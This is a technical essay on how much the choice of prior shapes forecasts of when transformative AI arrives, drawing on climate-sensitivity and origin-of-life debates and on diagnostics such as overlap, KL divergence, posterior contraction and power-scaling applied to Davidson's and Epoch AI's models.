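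Climate scientists have argued about flat priors because a flat prior can look like a way of assuming nothing. They were estimating climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. *Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005) showed that when observations are weak, the choice of prior has a large effect on the estimate, and that several natural-looking ways of describing ignorance give quite different answers.

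A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 watts per square metre. Sensitivity equals 3.7 divided by the feedback strength, which is the extra heat the Earth radiates for each degree of warming. Suppose observations put the feedback strength at 1.2, with a standard error of 0.5. One researcher starts with a flat prior over sensitivity and another with a flat prior over feedback strength, and both rule out sensitivities above some limit. The table gives each researcher's posterior probability that sensitivity exceeds 6 °C.

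| Prior is flat over | Limit of 10 °C | Limit of 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 31% | 49% |
| Feedback strength | 8% | 10% |

All four cases use the same observations. A flat prior over sensitivities from 0 to 20 °C starts with a 70% chance of more than 6 °C, which is a strong assumption. The upper tail stays close to the prior even after the observations are included, because sensitivities of 10 and 20 °C correspond to feedback strengths of 0.37 and 0.19, which a measurement with an error of 0.5 can barely distinguish.

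James Annan and Julia Hargreaves, climate scientists who submitted a critical comment on the paper, agreed that the paper showed the prior's influence well, but they had long objected to treating a wide flat prior over sensitivity as neutral. The dispute had practical consequences, since *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (Lewis, 2014) links the paper to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's use of such a prior in its 2007 assessment.

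Compute forecasts have the same problem at the upper end, where a prior that runs to 10^44 FLOP keeps its tail. The choice of scale also matters. A prior flat over raw FLOP up to 10^40, rather than over the exponent, would put 90% of its probability above 10^39. Using the exponent is much more sensible, but it is still an assumption.

In a published correction, Frame, Booth and colleagues reported that they had calculated their likelihoods incorrectly. They illustrated the error with the climate system's effective heat capacity, which is the ratio of heat absorbed to surface warming, both of which are uncertain. The waiting time in a compute forecast is also a ratio of two uncertain quantities, so it needs similar care.

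### How much of the spread in dates comes from the requirement

The waiting time is the gap between today's compute and the requirement, *d*, divided by the growth rate, *g*. Both are uncertain. Let *s*_x be the standard deviation of the requirement in OOMs and *s*_g the standard deviation of the growth rate. A small change in the gap moves the waiting time by 1/*g* times as much, and a small change in growth moves it by *d*/*g*² times as much in the opposite direction. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

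variance of waiting time ≈ *s*_x²/*g*² + *d*²*s*_g²/*g*⁴

In the example, *d* is 5 OOMs and *g* is 1.1 OOMs a year. If *s*_g is 0.3, the growth term is about 1.5 years² whatever the width of the prior, while the requirement term grows with the square of that width.

| Width (OOMs) | Requirement term (years squared) | Requirement's share of the variance | Share after applying the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
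| 1 | 0.8 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 68% | 67% |
| 4 | 13.2 | 90% | 82% |
| 8 | 52.9 | 97% | 86% |

The two terms are equal when the prior is about 1.4 OOMs wide. Published requirement priors are much wider, so better measurements of growth would do little to narrow the forecast dates. The values in the last column are lower because the cutoff removes one side of a wide prior. This reduces the prior's spread and increases the average gap, which gives errors in growth more time to accumulate.

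The approximation works best when the uncertainties are small. If growth turned out to be 0.5 OOMs a year, two standard deviations below the central rate, the linear formula would give 7.0 years to close a 5-OOM gap, but it would actually take 10. A bell curve for growth also gives a tiny probability to rates at or near zero, where the waiting time becomes infinite, so the true variance doesn't exist. A forecaster can avoid this by putting the distribution on years per OOM instead of OOMs per year.

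The assumption that the requirement and growth are independent is also weak. Someone who thinks a low requirement would attract investment sooner should expect low requirements and fast growth to go together. If the correlation between the two is −0.5 and the prior has a width of 4 OOMs, the total variance rises by about 30%, and that increase can't be attributed to either input alone.

Sobol indices are a more general way to divide up the variance because they don't require the model to be close to linear. An input's first-order index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's true value. Its total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned the true value of every other input. The difference between the two indices measures the input's interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of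 another.

The example has an interaction because slow growth adds more years when the gap is large. If years per OOM has a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.25, matching the growth figures above, then at a width of 4 OOMs the requirement's first-order index is 84%, growth's is 10%, and the remaining 6% is interaction. The total indices are 90% for the requirement and 16% for growth. At a width of 8 OOMs, growth's first-order index is only 3% but its total index is 9%, so the first-order index alone would understate growth's influence.

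For a complicated model, analysts estimate the indices by repeatedly running the model on two sets of random inputs that share the value of one input and differ in everything else. The correlation between the paired outputs is that input's first-order index. This can take many runs. *GAS* (2022), which builds low-compute approximations of autonomous vehicle models, needed about a million samples before its sampled indices converged on its analytical ones.

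All of these methods measure variance, which gives a lot of weight to extreme dates. Someone who only cares whether TAI arrives before 2030 should run the same analysis on the probability that it does, which may rank the inputs differently.

### When compute growth slows

When growth in effective compute slows, the same prior covers more years. In a simple projection from Davidson's takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, growth falls from about 0.7 OOMs a year to about 0.4, so a standard deviation of 3 OOMs covers 7.5 years instead of 4.3.

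Suppose the largest run grows by 1.1 OOMs a year for four years, reaching 10^31.4, and growth then slows to 0.5 OOMs a year. The dates for requirements below 10^31.4 don't change. Above that, each OOM takes more than twice as long, so the later dates spread out.

| Width (OOMs) | Median, steady growth | Median, with slowdown | 90th percentile, steady growth | 90th percentile, with slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
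| 2 | 4.6 years | 5.2 years | 6.9 years | 10.3 years |
| 4 | 5.0 years | 6.3 years | 9.4 years | 16.0 years |
| 8 | 7.0 years | 10.6 years | 15.1 years | 28.4 years |

Switching from the narrowest to the widest of these priors moves the median by 2.5 years under steady growth and by 5.4 years with the slowdown. The width of the prior therefore matters more for forecasters who expect compute growth to slow around 2030 than for those who expect it to continue or accelerate.

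### Results from the takeoff model

Davidson's takeoff model estimates when AI could readily automate essentially all cognitive tasks. Davidson took the model's requirement distribution from Cotra, but raised the requirement by one OOM because full automation is more demanding than TAI, and cut the chance that full automation takes more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. The main results come from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions.

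Some of Davidson's colleagues and critics thought Cotra's requirements too high, and Davidson reran the analysis with a lower distribution.

| Percentile | Cotra-based distribution, median about 10^36 | Lower distribution, median about 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

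Lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by almost ten years, the 10th percentile by under three years, and the 80th by 26. One would expect this if much of the probability at the early end comes from requirements that developers would reach soon under either distribution, while the late end depends on how far the prior extends upwards. But this test changes the prior's location, so it doesn't isolate the effect of width.

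Open Philanthropy's report also gives enough information to compare the requirement with some of the model's other assumptions.

| Change | Effect on the date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Requirement of 10^33 instead of 10^36, with a narrower capabilities gap | 6 years earlier |
| Requirement of 10^39 instead of 10^36, with a wider capabilities gap | 6 years later |
| Faster progress in algorithms | 2 to 5 years earlier |
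| Letting AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer | About 5 years earlier |

Between the first and second rows, Davidson raised the requirement and also widened the capabilities gap (the distance from 20% automation to full automation) from 3 OOMs to 6. For a given requirement, a wider gap means that useful AI appears earlier and speeds up later research. This partly offsets the delay from the higher requirement, so the requirement looks less important than it is.

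Even so, the table suggests that each OOM in the requirement shifts the forecast by about two years. At that rate, a three-OOM change has about as much effect as a more optimistic view of algorithms or of longer thinking. The requirement matters most in this model because its distribution extends well beyond three OOMs on either side, not because each OOM has an unusually large effect.

Davidson also varied each parameter from a conservative value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, the time from 20% to 100% automation, and the capabilities gap had the second largest. This ranking doesn't carry over to arrival dates. A narrower gap makes takeoff faster but delays full automation if the requirement stays the same. Varying one parameter at a time also misses interactions. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff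 Speeds*, which accompanied the report, describes this part as a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

The model does use one observation about the present, by rejecting random draws implying that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. It then redraws every parameter except the requirement, because Cotra had already adjusted that distribution for the absence of TAI and a second adjustment would count the same evidence twice. This is reasonable, but it means the check can't change the requirement distribution, although it lowers the median capabilities gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

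### Results from GATE

In Epoch AI's model, *GATE*, growth in compute depends on how an imagined planner divides world output between consumption and investment, including investment in chips and research. The planner aims to maximise the long-run value of consumption. Faster automation raises output, which pays for more compute.

The main published robustness results are in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Potlogea and Ho made it harder for automated tasks to compensate for unautomated ones, and they switched on three optional features meant to moderate the model's predictions. One reduces developers' returns from research, another gives investors a 50% chance that automation will stall at 30% of tasks, and the third prevents workers from moving out of automated jobs. With all three on, the world economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks,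 and growth exceeds 30% at around full automation. They concluded that the predictions are sensitive to key parameters, but less so than they had believed.

They report no run that varies the compute requirement, and their headline results couldn't show much about its effect anyway. Growth at 40% automation is the growth that occurs when AI reaches that level, whether that takes three years or thirty.

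*GATE*'s equations show how the compute needed for 40% automation depends on the requirement for full automation. Automation stays at 10% of tasks until effective compute has covered 45% of the distance, in orders of magnitude, from the largest run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10^25 FLOP) to that requirement. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. These are the resulting figures for the low, default and high requirements.

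| Requirement for full automation | Automation starts rising | 40% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 10^29.0 | 10^30.3 |
| 10^36.5 | 10^30.6 | 10^32.5 |
| 10^41 | 10^32.6 | 10^35.4 |

An eight-OOM range for full automation becomes a range of 3.6 OOMs for the start of the rise and about five for 40% automation. The range narrows because Epoch AI defined the capabilities gap as a fixed fraction of the distance to the requirement. If it had used a fixed number of OOMs, the start of the rise would have moved by the full eight. The fixed-fraction definition is part of the reason *GATE*'s early growth effects are fairly close together under different requirements.

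According to the announcement of *GATE*, the model's results consistently show that the world could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with conservative assumptions such as modest returns to hardware and software research. The high level of investment in the model helps explain this. By default, the model's planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho found that adding investor uncertainty and lower returns to research only reduced this to about 15%. Actual investment was a small fraction of that. With so much investment, compute grows through each OOM quickly, which narrows the range of dates produced by a wide requirement prior, just as a slowdown widens it.

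The model's uncertainty feature lets the planner consider several possible relations between compute and automation and discard those that conflict with what happens. But only one of them reaches full automation, while the rest level off below it. The planner can therefore be uncertain about whether full automation is possible, but not about how much compute it takes, so the feature can't fill the gap in the published tests. The paper's reason for this design is that a rival relation would soon make a wrong prediction and drop to zero probability. This is true in a model where automation follows compute exactly, but real evidence about automation is much noisier.

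Anyone can run the missing test in *GATE*'s online version by trying several requirements between 10^33 and 10^41 and weighting the resulting dates by their own prior. The model solves a large optimisation problem, and numerical errors can make its answers unreliable for some settings, so Epoch AI recommends changing a parameter slightly to see whether the result jumps. Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, not as its own predictions.

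Even a complete version of this test would leave the model's structure unchanged, and *GATE* acknowledges that trying different parameter values can't fully address structural simplifications. The takeoff model gives some idea of how much these simplifications can matter. Open Philanthropy reports that the takeoff model's median date for full automation is 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors median of 2053, although both use essentially the same requirement distribution. Most of the difference comes from letting AI speed up research and allowing more spending on training. Changing the structure moved the median about as much as lowering the requirement by five OOMs.

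## Measuring the difference between prior and posterior

Changing the width of the prior shows how far forecasters with different assumptions would disagree. Testing whether the data barely update the prior requires comparing a single forecaster's beliefs before and after the evidence. Statisticians have several measures of this difference, and most are easy to calculate for the running example of a bell curve centred on 10^32 FLOP and a sharp cutoff at 10^27.

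### Quantiles, overlap, divergence and contraction

The simplest comparison is between the percentiles of the two distributions.

| Percentile | Prior, width 4 | Posterior, width 4 | Prior, width 8 | Posterior, width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10^26.9 | 10^28.6 | 10^21.7 | 10^28.7 |
| 50th | 10^32.0 | 10^32.5 | 10^32.0 | 10^34.7 |
| 90th | 10^37.1 | 10^37.4 | 10^42.3 | 10^43.6 |

Every percentile rises, and the low ones rise most. With a width of 8 OOMs, the 10th percentile rises by seven OOMs and the 90th by a little over one. An observation that located the requirement would usually raise the low percentiles and lower the high ones, but here the high ones rise too.

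Other measures reduce the comparison to one number. The overlap is the area that lies under both curves, found by taking the smaller of the two densities at each value and adding up:

overlap = ∫ min(prior(*r*), posterior(*r*)) d*r*

Overlap ranges from 0, for distributions with nothing in common, to 1, for identical distributions. After a sharp cutoff at *c*, the posterior is zero below *c* and higher than the prior everywhere above it. The overlap is the area under the smaller of the two densities, so here it is the prior probability above *c*, 1 − *F*(*c*).

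Ecologists use the overlap between prior and posterior to find parameters that their data contain little information about. *Population size estimation with capture-recapture in presence of individual misidentification* (2023) uses Garrett and Zeger's idea of weak identification, where the data could in principle determine a parameter but contain so little information about it that the posterior resembles the prior. *Fitting stochastic predator-prey models using both population density and kill rate data* (2019) gives an example. The overlap for two of the model's parameters was nearly complete without data on how many prey the predators killed, and it nearly vanished when those data were included. For another set of simulated populations, the overlap was low with or without the kill data, although those data still made the estimates much more precise. Two analyses can therefore both have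 low overlap and still differ greatly in how much the data contribute.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much information the data add, and is usually given in nats. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between posterior and prior, weighted by the posterior:

divergence = ∫ posterior(*r*) × ln(posterior(*r*) / prior(*r*)) d*r*

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the evidence only rules out values below a cutoff *c*, and the prior gave those values a total probability of *F*(*c*), then the ratio of posterior to prior is 1 / (1 − *F*(*c*)) at every remaining value, so the divergence is −ln(1 − *F*(*c*)).

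Posterior contraction is the share of the prior's variance that the evidence removes. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) defines it as

contraction = 1 − (posterior variance / prior variance)

and reads a value near 1 as a sign of highly informative data and a value near 0 as a sign that the data provide little information. The next table gives all three measures for the running example.

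| Width of the prior (OOMs) | Overlap | Divergence (nats) | Contraction | Width of the posterior (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 30% | 3.4 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 42% | 4.6 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 48% | 5.8 |

### Why the widest prior seems to learn the most

By all three measures, the forecaster with the widest prior learns the most from the absence of TAI, but still ends up the most uncertain, with a posterior almost three times as wide as the narrowest one. The wide prior contracts so much only because it had put a lot of probability on requirements that developers have already passed. Removing that lower tail gives no information about where above 10^27 FLOP the requirement lies, and it makes very high requirements more likely. With a width of 8 OOMs, the chance that TAI needs more than 10^40 FLOP rises from 16% to 22%.

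The divergence, −ln(1 − *F*(*c*)), measures how surprised the forecaster should have been to see no TAI by now, since 1 − *F*(*c*) is the prior probability of that outcome. A larger divergence here means that the prior predicted the present less well.

The direct measurement imagined earlier, 10^31 FLOP with a standard error of 2 OOMs, would behave differently if a forecaster updated on it alone.

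| Evidence | Prior width (OOMs) | Overlap | Divergence (nats) | Contraction | Posterior width (OOMs) | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 10^27 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 30% | 3.4 | 10^37.4 |
| Cutoff at 10^27 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 48% | 5.8 | 10^43.6 |
| Measurement of 10^31 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 80% | 1.8 | 10^33.5 |
| Measurement of 10^31 | 8 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 94% | 1.9 | 10^33.5 |

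The contraction is again larger for the wider prior, but the two posteriors now nearly coincide. Their agreement is better evidence than any single contraction value that the data located the requirement. *Testing Inflationary Cosmology* (2019) explains that the divergence between two bell curves comes partly from the change in centre and partly from the change in width. In the last row, the narrowing accounts for more than 99% of the 0.95 nats because the measurement is only one OOM from the centre of the prior.

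The cutoff can also change the bell curve only so much, because a cutoff below the centre leaves more than half of the curve in place, however wide it is. The overlap can't fall below 0.5, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats (the entropy of a fair coin toss), and the contraction can't exceed 64%. Under a rule of thumb from Gimenez and colleagues, a parameter is weakly identified if the overlap is above 35%. *Population estimates of Bornean orang-utans using Bayesian analysis* applied this rule to counts of apes. The cutoff leaves the overlap above 35% at every width. The direct measurement does too, at both widths in the table, which suggests that 35% is too strict for this problem. The rule was developed for parameters that are themselves probabilities, with uniform priors, and there is no reason why it should carry over to bell curves measured in OOMs.

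Contraction also depends on the units. If the forecaster measured the requirement in raw FLOP instead of OOMs, almost all the variance would come from the extreme upper tail, which the cutoff makes more probable. With a width of 4 OOMs, the contraction would then be −12% instead of 30%, so the same evidence would appear to increase the forecaster's uncertainty. The divergence stays the same when a model is rewritten in different parameters, as *Interpreting Internal Consistency of DES Measurements* (2020) notes. Overlap doesn't change either.

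The cognitive science paper recommends checking the posterior z-score alongside contraction. To compute it, a researcher picks a true value from the prior, simulates the data it would produce, updates on those data, and measures how many posterior standard deviations separate the posterior mean from the true value. In the running example with a width of 4 OOMs, every simulated requirement above 10^27 FLOP produces the same observation, no TAI at 10^27 FLOP, and therefore the same posterior, with a mean of 10^32.8. That mean is 1.4 standard deviations too high if the true requirement is 10^28 and 2.1 too low if it is 10^40.

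The problem is also visible in the likelihood alone, without any prior. *Modelling multi-cancer screening data to infer on natural history of disease* (2026) fixes a parameter at one value after another and plots how poorly the model fits at each. If the data determine the parameter, the plot is U-shaped, with the best fit in the middle. If the fit worsens on only one side, the paper calls the parameter partially identifiable. The absence of TAI gives a plot of this second kind, because the fit worsens sharply below 10^27 and is equally good at all values above it.

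*Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) uses a stricter test, which requires the posterior to be concentrated relative to the prior and bounded on both sides, strictly inside the range the prior allows. A flat prior fails this test after the cutoff because the posterior extends to the prior's upper limit. A bell curve could meet the requirement for bounds on both sides, but only because its own upper tail falls away, which comes from the prior rather than the data.

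### Power-scaling

The measures so far compare a prior with a posterior. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) instead change the strength of the prior and the likelihood separately and see how the posterior changes. They raise one of the two to a power α, which strengthens it if α is above 1 and weakens it if α is below 1. Their software does this by reweighting samples from the original posterior, so it doesn't need to refit the model.

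If the posterior changes when the likelihood is adjusted but not when the prior is, this suggests that the data dominate. If it changes with both, the prior and the data may conflict. If it changes with the prior but hardly with the likelihood, this suggests that the data are weak relative to the prior. Kallioinen and colleagues give an example of the last case, in which a researcher believes that an event happens about once in 1,000 cases and then collects 100 cases, all negative. The history of AI is similar, since every training run so far has been a negative case.

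Raising a normal prior to the power α leaves its centre unchanged and divides its width by the square root of α. Setting α to 0.25, for example, would turn a width of 4 OOMs into 8. Power-scaling a normal prior is therefore the same as the width test with the centre held fixed. Kallioinen and colleagues recommend only values of α near 1, because small changes keep the prior close to what the forecaster believes. The table uses a slightly larger range to make the effect visible.

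| α | Equivalent prior width (OOMs) | Posterior median, scaling the prior | Posterior median, scaling the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 10^33.3 | 10^32.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 10^32.5 | 10^32.5 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 10^32.1 | 10^32.5 |

The last column doesn't change because a sharp cutoff makes the likelihood either 0 or 1, and both numbers stay the same when raised to any positive power. The diagnostic therefore shows sensitivity to the prior but not to the likelihood.

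Raising the likelihood to a power α is roughly like changing the number of observations. This has no effect with a hard cutoff, because a second report that 10^27 FLOP has not produced TAI adds nothing to the first. The cutoff itself still moved the median from 10^32 to 10^32.5. If the cutoff is softened to allow a 30% chance that developers would have missed TAI even with enough compute, the median ranges from 10^32.2 to 10^32.5 as α goes from 0.5 to 2. This makes the likelihood seem to matter a little more, although the evidence is weaker. A small response to scaling the likelihood is therefore a poor reason to think that the data are informative about high compute requirements.

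Power-scaling can also miss a problem. Raising a flat prior to a power leaves it flat, so if the prior is flat and the cutoff is sharp, neither kind of scaling changes the posterior. The median still depends on the prior's upper limit, which the forecaster chose. Kallioinen and colleagues warn that finding no sensitivity only rules out sensitivity to this kind of change. Power-scaling also can't move a bell curve's centre, so it wouldn't show how the posterior would change if the centre should have been 10^35.

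### A precedent from the origin of life

Astrobiologists have had a similar argument over a single observation, that life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet became habitable. Many people have taken this as evidence that life starts easily wherever conditions are right. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, tested how much of that conclusion comes from the data.

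They assumed that life starts at random at some average rate λ per billion years. In their optimistic case, life began within 0.2 billion years of the planet becoming habitable, and it had to begin within 3 billion years to leave time for people to evolve and ask the question. Nobody could observe a planet where life started too late for observers, so the likelihood is the chance of a start within 0.2 billion years given a start within 3:

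likelihood(λ) = (1 − e^(−0.2λ)) / (1 − e^(−3λ))

The likelihood is close to 1 for very high rates and close to 0.2/3, or about 0.07, for very low rates, so the observation favours a very high rate over a very low one by a factor of 15. But the curve is almost flat at both ends, so the data can't distinguish a low rate from one a billion times lower. At both ends the posterior keeps the shape of the prior, as it does for requirements above the cutoff.

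Spiegel and Turner tried three priors: one flat over the rate, one flat over its logarithm, and one flat over the average waiting time (the inverse of the rate). All three allowed rates of up to 1,000 per billion years. With a lower limit of 0.001 for the second and third priors, their formula gives these results.

| Prior is flat over | Prior chance that the rate is below 1 | Posterior chance | Divergence (nats) |
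|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.002 |
| Logarithm of the rate | 50% | 9% | 0.45 |
| Average waiting time | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.008 |

Spiegel and Turner's figure for the middle row is about 12%, which doesn't change the pattern. In the first and third rows, the forecaster is almost certain both before and after seeing the data, but of opposite conclusions. The same likelihood produces over 50 times as much divergence in the middle row as in either of the others. Divergence therefore depends on both the prior and the data, and can't be quoted as a property of the data alone.

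Spiegel and Turner preferred the logarithmic prior, but its lower limit is arbitrary. If the limit is 10^−11, or life starting about once in the galaxy, the posterior chance of a rate below 1 rises from 9% to 24%. At 10^−22, or about once in the observable universe, it is 38%. They also argued that Lineweaver and Davis's earlier finding that life is probably common came almost entirely from an implicit flat prior. Brendon Brewer had made a similar argument in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008).

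In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) looked for conclusions that people with different priors would share. Spiegel and Turner had fixed the time that intelligence takes to evolve at a few possible values, while Kipping estimated it jointly with the rate at which life starts. Kipping compared only the extremes, where life starts either much faster or much more slowly than it did on Earth. The ratio of their likelihoods, called a Bayes factor, doesn't depend on the prior over rates. Undisputed microfossils gave a Bayes factor of at least 2.8 in favour of a fast start, and more controversial traces of carbon in zircon crystals gave at least 8.7. Kipping also found odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence rarely evolves.

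For early dates, the minimum factor is the planet's habitable lifetime divided by twice the time life took to appear. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, applied this formula to a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. With a habitable lifetime of 5.3 billion years and about 0.2 billion years for life to appear, the factor is 13, above the conventional threshold of 10 for strong evidence. Kipping cautioned that the date might prove wrong and that conditions like Earth's could be rare.

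This improves on Spiegel and Turner's treatment, but the conclusion still depends on the prior. Someone who began with even odds would now favour a fast start by 13 to 1, whereas someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against it would still be at about 77 to 1 against. People with different priors can agree on the factor by which the evidence should change their odds.

For TAI, even that agreement doesn't help much, because the Bayes factor between any two requirements above a sharp cutoff is exactly 1. Spiegel and Turner thought that finding a second, independent origin of life would settle much more than the early date, because it would be very improbable if the rate were very low. A compute forecaster likewise needs evidence that would be improbable if the requirement were very high. The capability results discussed earlier could provide it, but only if we assume a link between them and TAI.

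### Evidence already in the prior

All of these measures require the forecaster to say which beliefs came before the evidence, which can be hard when the forecaster already knew the evidence. Suppose one forecaster starts with the full bell curve and cuts it off at 10^27, while another, who already knows that TAI hasn't arrived, never puts any probability below 10^27. They have the same posterior and used the same facts. With a width of 4 OOMs, the first has an overlap of 0.89 and a contraction of 30%, while the second has an overlap of 1 and a contraction of zero, and so would seem to have ignored the data.

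Philosophers call a version of this the problem of old evidence. Someone who already knows a fact gives it a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, so updating on it changes nothing, even if it was their best reason for holding a belief. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) discusses the problem for the origin of life, where everyone already knows that life exists on Earth. One response is to evaluate the likelihoods counterfactually, as they would have looked before life began. For TAI, this would mean asking what someone would have believed about the requirement if they had never learned how existing AI models turned out, which few people could answer with any confidence.

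Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, show how the same confusion can look like a disagreement about the data. Brewer's 2008 likelihood differs from a simplified version of Kipping's, but Brewer and colleagues derived a longer formula that contains both. The 2008 likelihood covers only when life began and treats the present age of the Earth as background knowledge. Kipping's treats that age as data too, and the longer formula adds the fact that anyone exists. None of the three is wrong if the prior leaves out whatever the likelihood includes. Even with all the evidence included, they conclude that life's early start doesn't rule out very low rates.

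The requirement distribution in Davidson's takeoff model already reflects the absence of TAI, and the model doesn't update it further. The overlap between the distributions at the start and end of the model is therefore 1, but this doesn't show that the absence of TAI played no part in the forecast.

The opposite mistake is to count evidence twice. This does no harm with a sharp cutoff, since cutting off the same tail again changes nothing, but it distorts the result when the evidence is graded. In the earlier example of three possible requirements, a test of research skill lowered the average exponent from 32 to 30.5. If the forecaster had already shifted the prior because of that test and then updated on it again, the average would fall to 29.5, and the average date would be 2.2 years away instead of 3.1. Measured from the original prior, the divergence would rise from 0.16 to 0.44 nats,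 and the double counting would look like learning.

Forecasters can adjust a prior until the resulting date looks sensible without noticing that they are doing so. Kallioinen and colleagues caution against repeatedly tuning priors until the warnings from power-scaling disappear. In one of their examples, a model predicting body fat from other measurements, they gave the effect of every measurement the same prior, which was too narrow for wrist size. When they rescaled the priors using the spread of the data, the sensitivity to the prior vanished. They considered this reasonable because nobody had meant the original prior to be informative, but noted that it might not be appropriate for a prior based on real knowledge. The diagnostic would show no warning after rescaling in either case, so readers also need to know how the forecaster arrived at the prior.

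### Errors in the model's structure

None of these measures tests whether the model is right. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) points out that a large gain in information from one set of data does not show whether the model can recover the true value. If a forecaster wrongly assumed that TAI requires a time horizon of ten working years when one month would be enough, a precise test result could produce high contraction while concentrating the posterior around the wrong requirement.

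The assumed growth of compute also doesn't affect overlap or divergence, provided the growth curve is fixed and always rising. Such a curve only relabels each compute requirement with a date, which changes neither measure. With a prior width of 4 OOMs, switching from steady growth to the accelerating curve described earlier moves the median date after the cutoff from 5.0 years away to 3.2, and the 90th percentile from 9.4 to 4.2. With either curve, the overlap between the prior and posterior over dates is 0.89 and the divergence is 0.11 nats.

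A forecaster can look for mistakes in the calculation by drawing thousands of compute requirements from the prior, simulating the evidence each would produce, and checking that the posteriors cover the true values as often as they should. This check can't test the model's assumptions, because every simulation follows them. A model with the wrong growth curve or the wrong link between capability and TAI can therefore pass every time.

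## Davidson's semi-informative priors and how far they set the result

Davidson is one of the few forecasters to publish a prior, evidence and posterior separately, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). Open Philanthropy published it two years before the takeoff model. It forecasts AGI, which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than the human.

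Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year, this person learns only how many researchers and how much compute the field uses, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks how likely this person should think it, at the start of 2021, that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. The answer ignores everything AI systems can do, and Davidson doesn't offer it as a final view. But because the model contains so little evidence, it is easy to remove that evidence and see how much of the answer remains.

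### Four inputs

The model generalises Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success and initially assumes that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures, the next trial has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding. AGI did not arrive in any of the 64 years from 1957 to 2020, so the rule gives it a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2036. The rule also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, both of which are unreasonably high.

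To avoid this, Davidson lets the forecaster choose four inputs. One is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule fixes it at 1/2, while Davidson prefers 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower that chance. The name comes from Laplace's rule, which gives the same answers as if one success and one failure had happened before the first trial. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 corresponds to one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. With half a virtual success, the same probability corresponds to only 149.5 imaginary failures, so each real failure lowers the chance more. Davidson favours values between 0.5 and 1.

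The third input is a start date, before which failures don't count. The fourth is the definition of a trial, which can be a year or some amount of research effort or compute.

If *p* is the first-trial probability and *v* the number of virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(1/*p* + *n*/*v*). With one virtual success, the chance that it fails is therefore (1/*p* − 1 + *n*)/(1/*p* + *n*). Multiplying the chances of failure over *m* trials cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves

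chance of success within *m* more trials = *m* / (1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

### Sixty-four failures against one assumption

To remove the evidence, one sets *n* to zero. The table compares the results for a 16-year period with and without the 64 failures.

| First-trial probability | No failures counted | After 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
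| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

With Davidson's preferred first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 years of failure to build AGI lower the forecast probability by about a sixth. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100, the ends of his preferred range, increases the forecast probability sixfold.

The formula adds 1/*p* and *n*, so each failed year has the same effect as raising 1/*p* by one. The 64 failures turn a first-trial probability of 1/300 into 1/364. It would take 900 failed years to turn 1/100 into 1/1000. The failures also do little to show which of those two starting values is better. The chance of 64 straight failures is 94% starting from 1/1000 and 61% starting from 1/100, so the evidence favours 1/1000 by a factor of only 1.5.

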